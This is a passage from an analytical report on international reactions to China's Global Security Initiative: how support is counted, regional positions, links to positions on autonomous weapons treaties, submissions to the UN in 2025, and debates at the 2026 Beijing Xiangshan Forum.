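Governments cannot formally join the GSI. More than 140 states signed memoranda on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme, and about 80 joined a "Group of Friends" of the Global Development Initiative. In *China's Global Security Initiative at Two* (2024), the MIT political scientist Fravel found no equivalent for the GSI. The ministry instead counts expressions of "support and appreciation", but Fravel found that it had published neither a complete list nor its criteria. The figure of nearly 160 supporters in the June 2026 white paper refers to the Global Governance Initiative, which has a Group of Friends with over 60 members.

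Statements about the Initiative vary in how much support they express. *China's Global Security Initiative Takes Shape in Southeast and Central Asia* (Freeman, Gill and McFarland, 2024) quotes many of them. Indonesia "takes note" of the Initiative, Thailand "will explore cooperation", Laos "attaches great importance" to it, and Kazakhstan "supports" it. Sri Lanka went further than most, declaring that it "firmly supports and actively participates", according to Fravel. Read strictly, only the last two statements express support. Such wording usually appears in a joint statement after a leader's visit and does not oblige the visitor to do anything.

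Group statements complicate the count of supporters. At a meeting on China-Africa cooperation in August 2022, "the African side" welcomed and supported the GSI. That December, Chinese and Arab leaders said in their Riyadh Declaration that they valued and appreciated it. Latin American and Caribbean governments confirmed their support in a joint declaration with China in May 2025, according to a study from Vietnam's Communist Party academy (Nguyễn 2026, *Nội dung Sáng kiến an ninh toàn cầu của Trung Quốc*). If the ministry counts every member of these three groups, they account for nearly 100 states, including South Africa and Brazil, which had declined to support the GSI publicly when Fravel reviewed their positions.

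Independent counts are much lower. Fravel examined 40 countries in the regional organisations that China had courted and found that 17 had formally supported the Initiative in a joint document with China. His sample leaves out most of Africa and Latin America, so the share may not hold worldwide. *China's Global Security Initiative (GSI) in Focus* (Darbey 2025), from an Indian defence institute, counted about 40 declared supporters and attributed other states' ambiguity to the Initiative's vagueness. *Beijing's initiatives to revise the global order*, from the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, graded governments from "Silent" to "Highly Supports". It found mostly rhetorical statements from governments that wanted to please Beijing, while some others stayed silent to avoid offending either side.

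Analysts disagree about which governments support the Global Security Initiative. Fravel treats Laos as a formal supporter, but Nguyễn does not. Freeman and colleagues write that Thailand has officially expressed support, although the Thai statement they quote promises only to explore cooperation.

CGTN (2026), China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, reports that more than 140 bilateral and multilateral documents had mentioned the GSI by the end of 2025. This is evidence of diplomatic effort, but one country can account for several documents, as Vietnam did by repeating its 2023 statement in 2024 and 2025. China has had less success at the UN, where Fravel found no reference to the GSI in any General Assembly resolution from 2022 or 2023.

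### Russia, Pakistan and Central Asia

Russia endorsed the GSI in September 2022 and again when Xi visited Moscow in March 2023. The GSI's principle of indivisible security matches Russia's case against NATO. Vasily Kashin, a Russian scholar, told CGTN that he approved of the GSI because, in his view, China is not trying to build alliances or expand its military presence. Iran expressed direct support for the GSI in a joint statement with China in 2023.

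According to Romaniuk's *Security Without Institutions* (2026), Pakistan is the South Asian state most closely aligned with the Initiative. This alignment rests on decades of military and intelligence cooperation between Pakistan and China, which both governments increasingly describe in the GSI's terms. Some Pakistani civil society groups worry about economic dependence on China and about infrastructure that could be used for surveillance.

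Four Central Asian governments (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) endorsed the Initiative individually around their May 2023 summit with Xi. Turkmenistan had promised in January 2023 to help implement it. In April 2025 the foreign ministers of all five countries said they were ready to use it against terrorism, extremism, separatism and transnational crime. The officials Freeman and colleagues interviewed did not object to its principles but often could not say what it contained beyond criticism of the West. One Kazakh expert saw it as a return to an "empire-like" relationship between China and other countries.

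In September 2022, months after the invasion of Ukraine, Xi promised to support Kazakhstan's "independence, sovereignty, and territorial integrity". Experts in Kazakhstan repeatedly cited this promise to Freeman and colleagues as evidence that China could help protect the region, where some fear Russian territorial claims. Russia can therefore cite the GSI's fourth commitment against NATO while its neighbours rely on the second against Russia. The Initiative's breadth helps China gain supporters, but it also makes their support a poor guide to what they would do in a dispute.

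The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which includes Russia, Pakistan and most of Central Asia, did not mention the GSI in its 2022 or 2023 summit declarations, although it ought to be the easiest place for China to obtain a collective endorsement. By 2024 every member except India had supported the GSI in its own joint statement with China. Fravel suggests that India's reluctance may explain the omission, and the organisation decides by consensus, the procedure that China defends in Geneva.

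### Southeast Asia

Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are divided over the Initiative. Fravel found formal support from Cambodia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam, interest in exploring cooperation from Thailand and the Philippines, and no formal support from Singapore or Brunei. The chair's statements after the ASEAN–China summits of 2022 and 2023 reported only that leaders "took note" of the Initiative.

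Southeast Asian governments like the GSI's emphasis on non-interference, which resembles ASEAN's own charter, and they want help against drug trafficking and online scams. Experts told Freeman and colleagues that they feared depending on China for security, and that the GSI might strengthen undemocratic governments or legitimise Myanmar's junta. In a 2023 survey cited by Fravel, 44% of Southeast Asian respondents had little or no confidence that the GSI would benefit the region, while 27% were confident or very confident. A third of the doubters feared that it would force ASEAN countries to take sides.

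In November 2022 Vietnam said that it "recognizes" the GSI, and during Xi's visit in December 2023 it said that it "welcomes and supports" the initiative. Despite these endorsements, regional experts described its government as particularly wary, largely because of the principle of indivisible security, which Moscow had used to justify invading Ukraine. Vietnam has its own disputes with China in the South China Sea. Nguyễn describes the official policy as support in principle without a commitment to specific measures, and recommends that Vietnam stay independent of frameworks that are still taking shape.

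### Africa, the Arab states and Latin America

Many African governments have done more than praise the GSI in general terms. At their 2024 summit with China, they adopted an action plan for 2025 to 2027 under which China promised to train 1,000 police officers and supply equipment. Nguyễn attributes their support to the GSI's emphasis on non-interference and its opposition to "colour revolutions", popular uprisings that Beijing blames on foreign powers. The GSI also comes without the political and human rights conditions that Western governments attach to their aid.

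These reasons appeal more to rulers than to the people they govern. *Africa as a Testing Ground for China's Global Security Initiative*, published by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an institute of the US defence department, reports that some African leaders share China's concern with regime security. Some African thinkers object to the Chinese model of ruling party control over national security because they remember one-party and military rule. They also worry that the Initiative's anti-Western framing will draw Africa into a rivalry and weaken its tradition of non-alignment. Nepal cited non-alignment when it explicitly declined to support the Initiative.

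Among the Gulf states, Kuwait has been enthusiastic about the initiative, while Saudi Arabia has expressed only appreciation. Fravel found no support from Qatar, Oman or Bahrain. *China's Three Global Initiatives* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that Middle Eastern governments mention the three initiatives in joint communiqués, but that few people there understand them well and many local governments do not know of them. The commission advises the US Congress and is consistently critical of Beijing, but its finding fits the modest wording of the Riyadh Declaration.

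Latin American governments mostly want help with transnational crime, cybersecurity and disasters. At an anniversary event for the GSI in April 2026, Dominica's ambassador declared firm support for it. In the remarks Zhao quotes, Peru's ambassador did not mention the GSI, but called for stronger multilateralism and complained that states applied international law inconsistently, a criticism that can apply to any great power.

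Across these regions, China mainly offers cooperation on policing under the GSI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) built a dataset of China's non-military security diplomacy and traced its efforts to build regional security arrangements around police forces. GIGA's *China's Global Security Initiative and Its Reception in the Global South* (2026) finds largely positive views among elites in Southeast Asia, East Africa and the Middle East, where governments are looking for alternatives to the United States. It argues that China offers them help with internal security, whereas Western governments mostly offer military cooperation for external defence. Governments that want police training have little reason to study China's views on autonomous weapons before agreeing to the wording of a communiqué.

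### India

India is the most important Asian state outside the American alliances to reject the GSI. Indian officials and analysts see it as a way for China to expand its influence and constrain India's, according to Romaniuk. They consider indivisible security inconsistent with China's conduct along the disputed border, where the two armies fought a deadly clash in 2020, its construction in contested territory, and its military support for Pakistan. India has responded by deepening cooperation with countries including the United States, Japan and Australia.

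Indian commentary was also sceptical of China's first proposals on military AI. *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore think tank, concluded that Beijing had started the discussion because it "wants to project itself as a responsible international player". It read the 2021 position paper as saying that countries should debate and "perhaps eschew" the use of AI in weapons. This reading credits China with too much, since the ministry accepted the development of advanced weapons in the same document. The suspicion about China's motives is reasonable but hard to test, because a government can seek a good reputation and still mean what it proposes.

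The Institute of Strategic Studies in Islamabad, which has close ties to the Pakistani government, wrote more favourably about China's 2025 arms control white paper. The institute's paper, *China's White Paper on Arms Control*, discusses the document in the context of arms races and rapidly spreading technology, and calls its presentation of Chinese policy comprehensive. The two institutes' judgements are consistent with their countries' relations with Beijing.

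### The United States, its allies and Europe

The main American objection is that the GSI targets the United States and its alliances. The congressional commission argues that China uses it to undermine American leadership and to normalize its own selective use of "non-interference". Fravel reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese texts, finding the GSI clearest about what it opposes. He notes that the official news agency Xinhua published a long attack on "U.S. Hegemony" the day before the Concept Paper came out, though the Concept Paper itself contains almost no criticism of the United States. Chinese experts reply that the proposals would improve the existing order and are not meant to overturn it, as a former president of China Foreign Affairs University said in April 2026.

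The evidence favours the American reading of the GSI's purpose, since Xi and Wang Yi both attacked blocs when they introduced it. But a state can approve of most of the six commitments without opposing alliances. Thailand and the Philippines, both American treaty allies, agreed to explore cooperation under the Initiative.

Other allies are more reserved. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to the allies' reluctance to criticise an American-led system to which they belong. Nguyễn counts Japan and Australia, along with the United States, among the GSI's strongest critics, although they seldom confront it directly, and reports that they find it vague, opaque and more beneficial to China than to the world. Australia has a particular reason for criticism, because Chinese diplomats, including Li Song, who presented the 2021 position paper, regularly attack AUKUS, its submarine pact with Britain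 and the United States. Japan's 2026 Diplomatic Bluebook warns that some states are trying to revise the international order according to their own views of history and values, though the passage does not name China or the GSI.

China and South Korea both belong to CICA, an Asian confidence-building organisation that Beijing hoped would promote the Initiative. CICA's members did not mention the Initiative in their 2022 summit statement, and Fravel thought a consensus unlikely because members such as South Korea and Israel have close ties to Washington. Seoul's experience with THAAD probably adds to its caution.

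EU governments have not endorsed the GSI. According to Nguyễn, they find it vague, fear that it would weaken NATO, and doubt China's neutrality because of its position on Ukraine. Germany, France and the Netherlands share the GSI's commitments to sovereignty and the peaceful settlement of disputes, but also want commitments to human rights, international law and transparency. The Concept Paper does not list Europe among its priority regions, though it was published a year after Russia invaded Ukraine. GIGA urges Germany to compete by offering more security cooperation to countries in the Global South, and to discuss the harder military questions with Beijing.

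### Does support extend to weapons?

Supporting the GSI does not commit a state to any position on military AI, and supporters' positions on autonomous weapons differ widely. The table lists some governments' statements on the GSI alongside their policies on a treaty. The GSI entries for South Africa and Brazil date from 2024.

| Government | On the GSI | On a treaty on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
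| Russia | Endorses it | Sees no convincing case for new restrictions |
| Pakistan | Supports it | First state to call for a ban, in 2013 |
| Sri Lanka | "Firmly supports and actively participates" | Asked for negotiations in September 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Supports it | Co-sponsored a draft protocol in 2023 |
| Iran | Supports it | Abstained in October 2026 on a call for negotiations |
| Saudi Arabia | Appreciates it | Abstained in October 2026 on a call for negotiations |
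| South Africa | No public support | Wants a binding treaty |
| Brazil | No public support | Proposed negotiations in November 2026 |
| India | Rejects it | Has called a binding treaty premature |

A government's view of the GSI does not reliably predict its view on autonomous weapons. Russia and Pakistan are two of the GSI's firmest supporters, but they disagree about whether a treaty is needed. India rejects the GSI but agrees with China that the CCW should keep its consensus rule.

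Many supporters of the GSI want stricter rules on autonomous weapons than China does, and want them sooner. The draft that Kazakhstan co-sponsored with Nigeria, the Philippines and several Latin American states would have prohibited weapons that operate without meaningful human control. A swarm that nobody can recall would probably fall under that ban but not under China's. At a conference in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument. Caribbean governments did so again that September, and West African governments followed in Freetown in April 2024. Many of these states belong to groupings that have welcomed the GSI.

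The smaller states want a broader ban than China does because most of them have no advanced autonomous weapons, so they would give up little and might be safer. China is developing many such weapons and wants to keep them. The smaller states could cite the GSI to support their position. Under its principle that no state should gain security at another's expense, a country with no defence against swarms has a stronger case for a broad ban than a country that builds them has for a narrow one. The smaller states' diplomats have mostly relied on humanitarian law and ethics instead.

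Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia have voting records closer to China's, but they are a small group. The best candidates for any coalition around China's narrow ban might be states that want some rule but would accept less than a treaty on all weapons without human control. No government has publicly adopted China's five criteria.

### What governments told the UN in 2025

By the deadline of 11 April 2025, 31 governments and the European Union had answered the General Assembly's request for views on military AI, according to the Secretary-General's 2025 report. They included China, Russia, Pakistan, Iran, Egypt and Indonesia, as well as Japan, South Korea and most of the larger European states. The United States had not replied by then, and neither had any government from Central Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, where China reports some of its warmest support for the GSI. Many governments in these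 two regions have small foreign ministries and few AI specialists, so their silence may reflect limited capacity more than indifference.

The Secretary-General distinguishes roughly between what "many" states said, what "several" said, and what the report records without any indication of number. Those distinctions give some idea of how far China's arguments have travelled:

- **Human control:** many governments stressed that people must always keep control and responsibility. They differed over what this means. Some used terms such as "meaningful human control", while others objected that nobody had defined them or that they might hinder legitimate research.
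- **Peaceful uses:** several governments wanted no obstacles to the peaceful use of AI, particularly by developing countries. The report also records a warning against discriminatory export controls, without indicating how many states shared it.
- **Absolute military advantage:** China's demand appears in the report, again without any indication of how many states agreed.

There is no sign that many other states have taken up the demand about military advantage. The argument about access to technology has found more support, which fits what developing countries generally want from China. Human control is popular, but Beijing cannot claim the idea as its own because Western and developing countries also support it.

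Governments also disagreed about what form any rules should take and where to discuss them. Some preferred a legally binding framework for military AI, while others saw no need for new law at present. Some thought the CCW's expert group, China's preferred forum, was the best place to discuss the whole subject. Others replied that its mandate covered only autonomous weapons and that not every state belongs to the convention. Several proposed a dedicated UN process, such as a working group open to all states. One complaint, which China shares, was that summits and declarations outside the UN had not taken every relevant state's views into account.

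In its reply, Argentina shared several of China's concerns but did not adopt China's position. It warned against premature rules that would restrict the independent development of legitimate defence technology, and asked for cooperation to narrow the technology gap between states. It also wanted "verifiable safeguards" and treated meaningful human control as a condition for using AI. China has not asked for verification of military AI.

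Austria endorsed the American-led political declaration, the 2024 Seoul Blueprint and a Paris declaration on keeping human control of AI-enabled weapons, and repeated its demand for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria and Germany lead the working group on oversight that grew out of the American declaration. Austria regards voluntary agreements among like-minded states and a universal treaty as complementary, whereas China has refused to join most of these agreements and has been cautious about a treaty.

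### Beijing, September 2026

Chinese officers have begun to present the GSI abroad as a way to deal with military technology. In May 2026, Meng Xiangqing of China's National Defense University praised the GSI and the Global Governance Initiative at the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual defence meeting in Singapore. Meng also urged countries to prevent a "regulatory vacuum" in the military use of emerging technologies, according to People's Daily Online's *China offers wisdom, solutions to int'l community amid global turbulence* (2026).

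China hosts its own counterpart to that meeting, the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, which the Concept Paper names as a platform for the GSI. The thirteenth forum ran from 15 to 17 September 2026. The defence ministry expected nearly 100 official delegations and more than 60 officials at or above the rank of minister or chief of general staff, according to China Military's *13th Beijing Xiangshan Forum welcomes nearly 100 delegations* (2026). Attendance, like polite wording in a communiqué, does not amount to endorsement. The United States sent a delegation led by Brigadier General Stacy Kihara of its Beijing embassy after a more senior Pentagon official withdrew days beforehand, according to CNA's *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*.

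The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that on 16 September Defence Minister Dong Jun cited militaries' misuse of new technologies as a reason for countries to consult on governance and hold security dialogues on AI, outer space and the deep sea. He called for more risk assessment, exchange of experience and rule-making. He also asked for "partnership rather than alliance", a phrase the foreign ministry's head of security cooperation had used in April to describe the GSI.

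None of this committed the PLA to anything. In the remarks reported by CNA and The Straits Times, Dong proposed no specific limit, did not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons, and offered countries more military equipment and technology. He did say that major powers should take the lead in global security governance, which implies that China accepts a larger share of the responsibility.

Delegates from several countries that have supported or shown interest in the GSI spoke more urgently about the dangers of AI. Thailand's defence minister, Adul Boonthumjaroen, said the pressing question was how to build an international order, not who would be most powerful. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, warned that AI was speeding up decisions while disinformation destroyed public trust before governments could respond. Representatives of Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos also expressed concern,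 according to The Standard's *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (2026). Jürg Lauber, a vice-president of the Red Cross committee, said that preserving human judgment and control over force was becoming more pressing as weapons grew more autonomous.

The most detailed proposals came from a session on AI safety that Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology moderated. Obaid Al Ketbi, a retired general and former foreign ministry official from the United Arab Emirates, wanted governments to set clear red lines for AI in military operations. He also wanted security audits of AI companies working in conflict zones, openness about who built a system and who uses it, and verification by experts, according to *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum* (Feng and Shen, 2026). Audits and verification go beyond what the Chinese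 government has proposed, but Al Ketbi spoke for himself, and the audits would apply to companies rather than armies.

Vladimir Norov, a former secretary-general of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, supported China's plan for a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) because he thought AI needs an institution for human oversight. WAICO is limited to civilian AI, so it could not supervise the uses that worried the generals. David Santoro, who heads the Pacific Forum, an American think tank, thought AI arms control was not yet possible and that governments should discuss how they see and use the technology.

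Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, came closest to challenging China, the host, on its own principle. He described growing competition in technology and arms as a "spiral of insecurity" and asked how a country could "strengthen our own security without weakening the security of others". His question restates the GSI's fourth commitment almost exactly, though Fravel did not find Singapore among the Initiative's formal supporters. The audience included officers serving under China's defence minister. Chan said that a rising country might assert itself to settle old grievances, but that its rise could look very different to those around it, and that not every advantage needed to be pressed at once. He also welcomed China's wish to be a responsible major country and said that a modernising PLA could contribute to regional stability.
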